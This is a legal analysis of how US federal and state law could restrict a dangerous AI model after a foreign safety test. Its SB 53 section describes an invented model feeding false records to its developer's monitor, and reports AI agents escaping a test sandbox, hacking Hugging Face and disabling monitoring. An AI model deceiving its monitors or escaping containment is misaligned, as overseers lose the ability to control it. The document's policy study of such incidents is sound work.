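Export controls depend on a user's citizenship and residence, which are poor predictors of who will misuse a model. The regulations' term "foreign person" covers an engineer in California on a work visa, but not an American criminal or a foreign criminal with permanent residence in the United States.

The June order gave every large developer a good reason to build a nationality check, so the next order may protect people inside the United States less than the first one did. If a developer offered its model only to citizens and permanent residents from the start, and kept the weights on American servers, BIS would have no export to stop.

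The order took a useful tool away from defenders. The security executives told Lutnick that he had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Foreign customers also had an alternative. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of a new model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders, Lawfare reported.

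The law also makes it harder to work with the testers who report problems. AISI is part of a foreign government, and the main sentence of Lutnick's letter made no exception for allies. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but under the order's wording it would have needed a licence to use the model again, even to check whether Anthropic's new filter worked.

A licence would have been hard to get, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. The section allows one exception, for certain exports that a US government agency makes or receives. The EAR have another exception for official use by cooperating governments such as Britain's, but section 744.22 does not include it.

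To avoid this, officials should name AISI as an approved user from the first day in any letter prompted by a British warning. Lutnick could presumably have exempted AISI on 26 June, when he exempted a list of named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Without an exemption, the government may lose the help of the people who best understand the problem just when the developer has a fix that needs testing.

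CAISI could also run AISI's tests itself. But AISI would still need to see enough of the results to judge whether the repair had worked, and those results might contain the kind of technical information that BIS wanted to control.

### A letter in versions A and B

In version A, BIS can send a letter before the launch requiring a licence for exports, but it cannot forbid the launch itself. A developer with nationality checks could still release the model to Americans on the planned date, while one without them would probably have to delay.

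The letter would have its strongest legal basis if it restricted the weights. Sending them abroad is an export, and giving them to a foreign employee in the United States is probably a deemed export. But restricting the developer's own foreign employees could stop people who know how to repair the safeguards from doing so. Rozenshtein raised this objection within days of the June order, and Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees in his first round of changes. A new letter should exempt the developer's foreign employees from the start.

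Ten days is enough time if the agencies work together. CAISI could spend the first few days repeating AISI's test and comparing the model with others on the market, while the intelligence agencies look for the link to a hostile military service. BIS could then send the letter before launch. Officials might not need to send it, because after June a developer would take a credible warning seriously. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers have seen that BIS can restrict a model's spread if they don't take the voluntary path in the June executive order.

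Version B is close to the Anthropic case. The developer already serves customers in the United States and abroad, so it could comply within hours. It would also have the strongest reason to challenge the order, because it would lose income every day and could argue that its customers are using a service rather than receiving an export. BIS could use AISI's finding to help explain the danger, but not to rebut that argument.

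BIS might have a better case if the developer runs the model in data centres abroad, because each new copy of the weights sent there is an export in the ordinary sense. A licence requirement could stop the developer from adding foreign servers or updating the copies on them. The developer could still serve foreign customers from the United States, unless hosted access also counts as an export.

A narrower letter would have a better chance in either version. BIS could restrict access from the countries that section 744.22 covers and require the developer to ensure that customers elsewhere are not acting for those countries' military services. Most foreign users, including AISI, would keep their access. However, this would be a poor response if officials are worried about ordinary criminals, because section 744.22 is about military intelligence and doesn't cover a ransomware gang with no ties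 to a government.

### Version C and published weights

In version C, anyone can already download the weights. The EAR generally do not apply to software or technology that is "published", meaning its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. Section 744.22 covers only items subject to the EAR, so a letter about published weights would have no effect.

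The licence terms could matter. Many people call a model "open" even when its licence forbids certain uses or limits who may pass on copies. BIS could argue that weights with limits on redistribution are not published. That argument would be weaker where the licence only bans harmful uses. Even if the argument succeeded, BIS would not recover any copies already distributed.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the same exclusion for Fable 5, because so many people had access to the model. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because if using a hosted model does not release it, selling access to the public does not publish it either. But if the government insists that every customer received a release of Fable 5, Anthropic can reply that it had released the model to the general public. The government would then have to rely on Anthropic's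 terms of service, which restrict what customers may do with the model.

BIS has written one rule specifically about weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it created a control category for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 reporting order. The rule excluded open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* noted, so it did not cover version C. The exclusion, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, uses the EAR's existing definition of "published".

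The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as gone, but Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. If the rule remains formally in force, BIS could start enforcing it again and control a developer's private weights without having to show a military intelligence risk. BIS would still have no rule about hosted access.

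BIS could also narrow the exclusion for published material so that the EAR cover published weights of the most dangerous models. The EAR already cover some kinds of published encryption software and certain files for 3D-printing guns. A developer would probably challenge the change as a restriction on speech. ECRA may create another obstacle, because section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its emerging technology power on exports protected by section 1702(b) of title 50, which include "informational materials" such as books and films, with some exceptions. The Harvard essay says the EAR lack this limit, but it appears in govinfo's text of section 4817, one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Weights that anyone can download look more like informational materials than a paid online service does.

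Timing matters more here than in the other versions. Suppose the developer in version A plans to publish its weights rather than sell access, and BIS sends its letter on day nine, while the weights are still private and subject to the EAR. The government would argue that uploading them to a public website sends them abroad and therefore needs a licence. The developer would answer that publication takes them outside the regulations, and that the EAR do not generally require permission to publish. No court has settled this for AI weights. The government's argument is at least plausible before the upload but much harder to make afterwards.

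Once the weights are public, BIS has only limited options. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control at that point but that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. For example, BIS can restrict exports of the advanced chips needed to run large models at scale, and it can require a licence for an improved version not yet published. Neither step would stop someone in Oslo who already has the weights and enough computing power to run them. Export control law would not apply to an American citizen using the model in Ohio, even if the weights had never been published.

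## Other federal statutes that could reach a dangerous model

Export control law cannot stop Americans from using a dangerous American model, but two other federal statutes might. Under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, the FTC could ask a court to stop a company from selling an unsafe product, though such cases often take years. The Atomic Energy Act lets a court block the release of nuclear weapons secrets. The President's emergency economic powers mainly restrict dealings with foreigners, and purchasing law only keeps a model out of government systems and contracts.

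### Emergency economic powers

The Institute for Law & AI explains that the President can use IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, only for an emergency that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The transaction that the President restricts must also involve a foreign country or national.

A threat from an American company's model does not become foreign because AISI, a British body, found it. Officials would have to point to people abroad who are likely to misuse the model, such as a ransomware gang in Russia. They might not need to declare a new national emergency, because President Obama declared one in 2015 over hacking by people outside the United States, and later presidents have repeatedly renewed it. President Biden's 2023 order relied on that emergency when it called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

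Unlike the export rule behind the June letter to Anthropic, IEEPA can cover ordinary criminals abroad. It covers transactions as well as exports, so the government wouldn't have to prove that using a hosted model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that American sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. In version B of the invented case, where the developer serves the model online, the President could forbid sales to foreigners until the model passed a safety evaluation, a use of IEEPA that the Institute for Law & AI suggests. The Treasury, which runs most sanctions, has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, so a first order would need more preparation. With a draft ready, the President could declare an emergency and sign the order on the same day.

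The main obstacle is IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied on it to block restrictions on TikTok, because the app carries its users' videos. Nobody knows yet whether the exemption protects AI models. The Institute for Law & AI says the law is unclear about sending model weights abroad. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued over the June order, argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

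The government has a decent argument that the exemption doesn't cover a chatbot's answers. The Treasury has long read the exemption as covering works that already exist, not works made to order, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks. That reading helps the government less in version C, where the published weights are a finished file.

The Supreme Court's tariff decision leaves this use of IEEPA mostly intact. On 20 February 2026, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts, the Court struck down two sets of tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains the Court's central reasoning that a power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the separate power to tax them. An order to stop selling a model to foreigners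 is a prohibition, which IEEPA expressly allows, whereas a fee on every foreign subscription would look much more like a tax. The decision also makes it riskier for the government to rely on a loose reading of any other word in the statute.

One reading of IEEPA would extend it to Americans. Large developers have foreign investors, so a government lawyer could argue that a model is property in which a foreigner has an interest, and that the President can therefore forbid anyone to use it. Courts have sometimes read "interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity that it suspected of supporting terrorism, although an American corporation held legal title to them. But that case centered on a foreign threat. The government would probably lose if it barred an Ohio company from using a model hosted in Ohio on the ground that a foreign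 pension fund owned some of the developer's shares.

The Institute for Law & AI also describes an older emergency power that doesn't require foreign involvement. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids from more than five miles away. Congress had radio transmitters in mind. A creative lawyer could argue that the wording covers data-centre machines, but no president has used the section that way, and the institute thinks it unlikely that one will.

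### The 2019 order on foreign-adversary technology

President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It lets the Commerce Department block deals in computing and communications technology from suppliers that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, which affects what Americans can use at home. In June 2024 Commerce used the order to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and gave the company until late September to stop sending updates to existing American customers.

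If AISI had found the same hacking ability in Kimi K3, the Chinese model it tested with CAISI, the 2019 order would be an obvious place to start. The order is a poor fit for an American product because it depends on who supplied the technology. The Harvard essay points out that the order targets imports rather than exports, and that agencies have to determine which countries or persons are adversaries. A British warning that a model is dangerous would not make the California company that built it an adversary.

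Some American companies build products on published Chinese weights, and Commerce could make the narrower argument that a Chinese firm designed part of such a product. This would take time, because Commerce's rules give companies 30 days to answer an initial finding. The companies could also raise the exemption for informational materials, because the order rests on IEEPA.

### What agencies can refuse to buy or use

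An agency that distrusts a model can usually stop using it. It can choose another supplier, let a contract run out, or end the contract early under a standard clause that lets the government cancel for its own convenience. An official who had AISI's report could ask agencies to take the model off federal networks within days. In version C, agencies could also block the published weights on their own machines.

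The government could try to use its buying power to change what a developer does outside its federal contracts. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a contract clause that would forbid federal contractors to publish an advanced model until someone had reviewed it and found it safe. A contractor would have to follow the clause for all its customers, but a developer could avoid it by giving up federal business.

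The President can set purchasing policy under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, and courts generally ask whether the policy has a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient buying. The institute thinks a safety clause in AI contracts would probably pass. That may be right for a clause about the models an agency buys, but a clause about everything a company publishes is riskier. Several federal appeals courts refused to let President Biden use the same statute to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. Adding a clause to the government's purchasing rules would also take far longer than the ten days in version A.

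The institute goes further and suggests that the government could forbid contractors from dealing with companies that reject its safety conditions. It calls this approach novel and aggressive but likely to hold up in court. The Pentagon tried a cruder measure in 2026 and could not defend it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth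 announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March, each designating it a "supply chain risk" under a different statute. This label lets the government exclude a supplier from certain contracts.

Section 3252 of title 10 lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons, to reduce the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Secretary must first find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

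Section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Other agencies can use it too, and it refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. An agency normally has to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but it can act first in urgent national security cases. Neither section makes it illegal for a private person to use the model.

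Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in San Francisco and won. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier arguing openly over contract terms. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by the official who was negotiating the contract. The file contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

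On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, where challenges under section 4713 must be filed, upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the company's claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

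Different wording explains part of the split, since a company can be "any person" without being an "adversary". It doesn't explain why one court found retaliation and the other did not. Lin examined the government's file closely and noted that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the military's assessment of the danger.

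For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work under section 4713. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

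### A test result as a supply-chain risk

AISI's result doesn't fit either section well. A model that can break into company networks endangers those companies, but the supply-chain laws protect the government's own systems from tampering. A finding that strangers could take control of an agency's model, for instance by hiding instructions on a web page it reads, would fit much better. In the invented case, the AISI staff who got past the safeguards were acting as customers, so officials would still have to show that the same weakness threatens an agency that uses the model.

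The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 makes that easier. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. The majority read "manipulate" to mean little more than skilfully operating or controlling something, and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Under that reading, an agency would not need to show that a developer had deliberately left its safeguards weak.

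Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant hostile acts carried out by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a supplier a risk just for being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Her reading seems closer to the statute, where "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Defenders of the majority can answer that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of those verbs.

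After AISI's warning, the developer would probably strengthen its filters so that the model refuses more hacking tasks. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could call this safety fix a supply-chain risk if it wanted the model for some of those tasks.

Even a valid designation would leave the model on sale to everyone else, but it can still put a lot of pressure on a developer. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. A developer facing such a loss might well delay a release. But officials would need to tie the designation to a real risk in government systems, because Lin's ruling shows the legal risk of a designation that looks like an excuse for punishment.

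### Safety claims that a foreign finding contradicts

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It protects American customers and requires no emergency, export or government contract. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Businesses that buy a product can count as consumers.

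Suppose that in version B the developer's website says its safeguards prevent customers from using the model to hack. AISI then tells the company that AISI staff got past the safeguards in every trial. If the company leaves the claim up without fixing the problem, the FTC has a strong case, because the claim is specific and important to buyers and the company has seen evidence against it. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them, which is hard to show once the company has AISI's report.

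Many safety statements are harder to challenge. "We take safety seriously" is too vague for a test to disprove. A company can truthfully say that its own testers found no way around the safeguards, but it may mislead people if it omits that AISI's testers found one. Results from a test with some filters switched off may not contradict a claim about the product on sale.

Under deception law, a developer can delete the misleading claim and keep selling the model. The law also favours companies that say little about safety. To restrict the model itself, the FTC would do better to argue that releasing it is unfair.

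### When a release might be unfair

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the FTC must show three things to prove that a practice is unfair: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

AISI's result is useful evidence of likely injury, and the FTC doesn't have to wait for an attack before acting. People also can't easily protect themselves. If a criminal used the model to steal a hospital's records, the patients could not have avoided the theft by choosing a different chatbot.

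The developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm, but that defence failed in 2010, when a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Neovi. Neovi's software let people create and send cheques without proving that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts, and the court held Neovi responsible for its own part in the injury.

The FTC would find it much harder to show that the harms outweigh the benefits. A frontier model helps a great many people with ordinary work, and some use its hacking skills to find and fix flaws. Neovi could have checked its customers' accounts at modest cost. The FTC's best argument would therefore be against selling the model without working safeguards, rather than against selling it at all. If better filters would stop most attacks and barely hinder honest users, the benefits of releasing the model without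 them are small. This argument is weaker in version C, because anyone with the weights can remove many safeguards.

The FTC may not want to bring such a case. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The commission set the order aside in December 2025, after the White House had asked it to review past actions that might burden AI innovation. A frontier model that breaks into networks could do far more damage than fake reviews, but the legal theory is similar because in both cases a company sells a general tool that some customers will misuse. The Institute for Law & AI also reports that some commentators think section 5 would be an "awkward tool" for national security risks.

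### What the FTC can get, and how long it takes

The FTC's fastest option is section 13(b) of its statute, which lets it ask a federal court for a temporary order while a case continues if it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law "or is about to violate" it. In version A, the FTC could ask a judge ten days before release to delay the launch for everyone, including Americans. The judge would weigh the FTC's chance of winning against the harm of a delay. The FTC has won emergency orders against outright frauds within days of filing, but a new theory about a widely useful AI model would be much harder to prove that quickly.

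A full case can take years. The FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham over poor data security in June 2012 and settled in December 2015. Most of the FTC's data security cases have ended in settlements that required better practices and outside audits. Some settlements required the company to delete models it had built with illegally collected data. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, after the FTC said its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

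Those examples suggest that a settlement could require a developer to fix its safeguards or suspend a product. The order would have to be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required reasonable data security without clearly specifying what the company had to do. AISI's work might be useful here, since an order could name a test and the result the model must achieve.

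The FTC's financial remedies are weaker. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the agency cannot use section 13(b) to recover customers' losses. But a company that violates an existing FTC order can owe more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC can also demand confidential business information for an industry study under section 6(b), without alleging wrongdoing. This power could be a useful backup if Congress lets the Defense Production Act lapse on 11 December.

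### If the finding concerns nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 could apply if AISI found that the model gave customers accurate, secret details of how to build a hydrogen bomb. The Act treats information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it, even if the person who worked it out never saw a classified document. The Act does not cover hacking, so it would not help with the finding in the invented case.

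Under the Atomic Energy Act, it is a crime to disclose restricted data with reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. The Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction before a disclosure happens. The Act covers disclosure to Americans without clearance as well as to foreigners, so an injunction could stop a model's use inside the United States.

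The government used this power in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine sent material to the Energy Department to check its accuracy, and the department replied that the material contained restricted data. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

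The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the injunction was lawful, so the case is a limited precedent. It does show that a judge may act within days when the danger is a nuclear weapon.

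Applying the precedent to an AI model would raise new problems. Unlike a magazine article, a model could give a correct design to one customer and nonsense to the next. The Energy Department would have to check the answers itself, and could not say publicly which were right. If AISI's finding concerned only a few kinds of question, a judge might order the developer to block those answers and leave the rest of the model available. But if the developer planned to publish the weights, filters would not be enough, and the government would have to ask the court to stop the whole release. Once the weights were public, the government would face the same problem as in September 1979.

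*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests the Act as a template for a new law that would classify dangerous AI research. The existing Act offers no such protection against an AI model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons.

### Comparing the powers

For an American model, the powers differ most in what they could do about customers inside the United States:

| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds | Speed | Use by Americans |
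|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | An emergency with a foreign source and a transaction with a foreign interest | The developer and others under US jurisdiction | Days, with a draft order ready | Continues; the order limits foreign dealings |
| 2019 technology order | A supplier tied to a foreign adversary | The supplier and its American customers | Usually months | Continues, because the order does not fit an American supplier |
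| Ordinary purchasing decisions | An agency's own choice | The agency and its contractors | Days | Ends only in government work |
| Supply-chain designation | A risk of sabotage or manipulation in government systems | The supplier and contractors on covered work | Days if urgent | Ends only in covered government work |
| FTC Act, deception | A misleading safety claim | The company that makes it | Days or weeks for a temporary order, often years for a full case | Usually continues once the company corrects the claim |
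| FTC Act, unfairness | Likely serious harm that people cannot avoid and benefits do not outweigh | The company that releases the model | Days or weeks for a temporary order, often years for a full case | A court could stop it, on an untested theory |
| Atomic Energy Act | A disclosure of restricted nuclear data | Anyone about to disclose it | Days | A court could stop it, for nuclear secrets only |

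## What state laws require of developers and allow officials to do

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to the state, but only California's SB 53 is in force so far. A bad test result from AISI would rarely count as an incident under any of the three laws, and none of them lets a state official hold back a dangerous model. A state attorney general could, however, ask a court to hold one back under older, broader laws. President Trump has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

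### Who has to report in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 reporting order. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

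The Act requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no penalty under the Act. The developer in the invented case is assumed to be large.

Much of the Act depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

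- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The developer has to report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
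2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The developer must send the report to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

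Only the state attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Why AISI's result would not trigger a report

The finding in the invented case doesn't match any of the four kinds. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it. The network it broke into was simulated, so it caused no injury or damage. The fourth kind doesn't require harm, but the model must deceive its own developer. In AISI's test, the model didn't do that; people got past its safeguards, and it did the hacking task they gave it.

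Suppose that in version B a ransomware gang actually uses the model to do $200 million of damage to a chain of shops. The developer would probably still have nothing to report to the state, because the damage is well under $1 billion and people directed the attack.

Suppose instead that AISI runs its hacking test on the developer's servers, where the developer's own software monitors the model. Halfway through a break-in, the model sends that software false activity records to keep it from interrupting the attack, and AISI describes this in its report. The model has deceived its developer to get around the developer's monitoring. A model that can hack into company networks and hide this from its developer also plausibly demonstrates a higher catastrophic risk, so the developer should file a report.

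The exclusion for evaluations covers only a test designed to elicit the deception itself, and AISI designed this one to measure hacking, though the developer's lawyers would still invoke the exclusion. If AISI had set out to see whether the model would lie to its monitors, the developer would not have to report the result, however alarming it was. The exclusion is sensible because without it developers might have to report many successful tests by their own red teams. But it also makes a foreign tester who looks directly for this danger less likely to trigger a report than one who finds it by accident.

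The reporting deadline is also a problem because the developer in version A could lawfully release the model before reporting the deception. If it discovers the deception on the day AISI's report arrives, its 15 days end five days after the release.

The definition excludes much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026. The Mythos 5 agent that invented identities during AISI's July tests was deceiving an open-source maintainer rather than Anthropic, and AISI found no real-world harm, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report the incident to California.

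OpenAI's case is less clear. In July its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI tools and data. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and mentions no injuries. OpenAI's duty to report would therefore depend on whether the agents had deceived the company to escape, and on what its test was designed to elicit. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which comes much closer to the fourth kind of incident.

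### Other ways a finding could matter in California

The Office of Emergency Services must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The Act doesn't define "member of the public", so an AISI official could presumably file a report. The official would have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which would be difficult with the original finding. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. If AISI's access agreement keeps its results confidential, AISI would also need the developer's consent.

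A submission could still be a useful tip. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A technical report from a government laboratory would be better evidence than most tips.

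A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before release. The company chooses its own thresholds and promises, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks them.

This is probably the most useful part of SB 53 for an official with AISI's report. Suppose the developer's framework promises not to release a model that can break into company networks unaided unless its safeguards withstand skilled attackers. AISI's report is strong evidence that releasing the model now would break that promise. If the framework promises only to "consider" outside tests, the developer can read AISI's report, disagree with it and release the model.

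A developer could also weaken its framework, and the Act gives it 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. In version A, the company might drop the promise on day 5, release the model on day 10 and publish the change on day 35. The attorney general would argue that the published version applies until the company publishes a new one. That seems the better reading, since people outside the company can't rely on a framework that it has secretly changed.

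**Statements about risk.** By the day it releases a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Giving AISI access for testing doesn't count as a release, so this summary may not exist yet when AISI's report arrives.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the summary said that outside testers had found no serious weakness, AISI's report would show that it was false. Leaving the report out might also be misleading if the summary praises the safeguards. The state wouldn't have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, as the FTC would, but it would have to show that the statement concerned a catastrophic risk. The developer would surely argue that breaking into one simulated network falls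 far short of causing $1 billion of damage.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company can't prevent these reports by contract or punish employees for making them. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on its investigation of their reports.

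Under SB 53's whistleblower protections, AISI's finding could reach the federal government even when the developer refuses to let AISI share it. An engineer on the developer's safety team who had read the report could take the matter to CAISI or the FBI without the company's consent. SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities, so it wouldn't protect the same engineer for telling AISI about internal tests. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed.

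### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also defined reportable safety incidents more broadly, to include a critical failure of technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. AISI's success in getting past the safeguards in every trial might well have qualified as a reportable incident.

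Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. The changes went well beyond the "clarifications" she described in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one closely modelled on SB 53. The new article drops the bar on unsafe deployment and uses California's definition of an incident.

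The maximum penalties also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law left out whistleblower protection and outside audits. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

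Legislators did win a shorter reporting deadline. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, but the law gives developers 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In the changed version of the invented case, the developer would have to report by day 3, a week before the release.

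Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the act uses the same four kinds of incident, so AISI's original finding would not trigger a report there either.

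| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
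| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. An auditor could therefore see how the developer had handled AISI's report. But the audit checks whether the developer complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, so a developer with an unsafe model could pass. The requirement begins more than a year from now.

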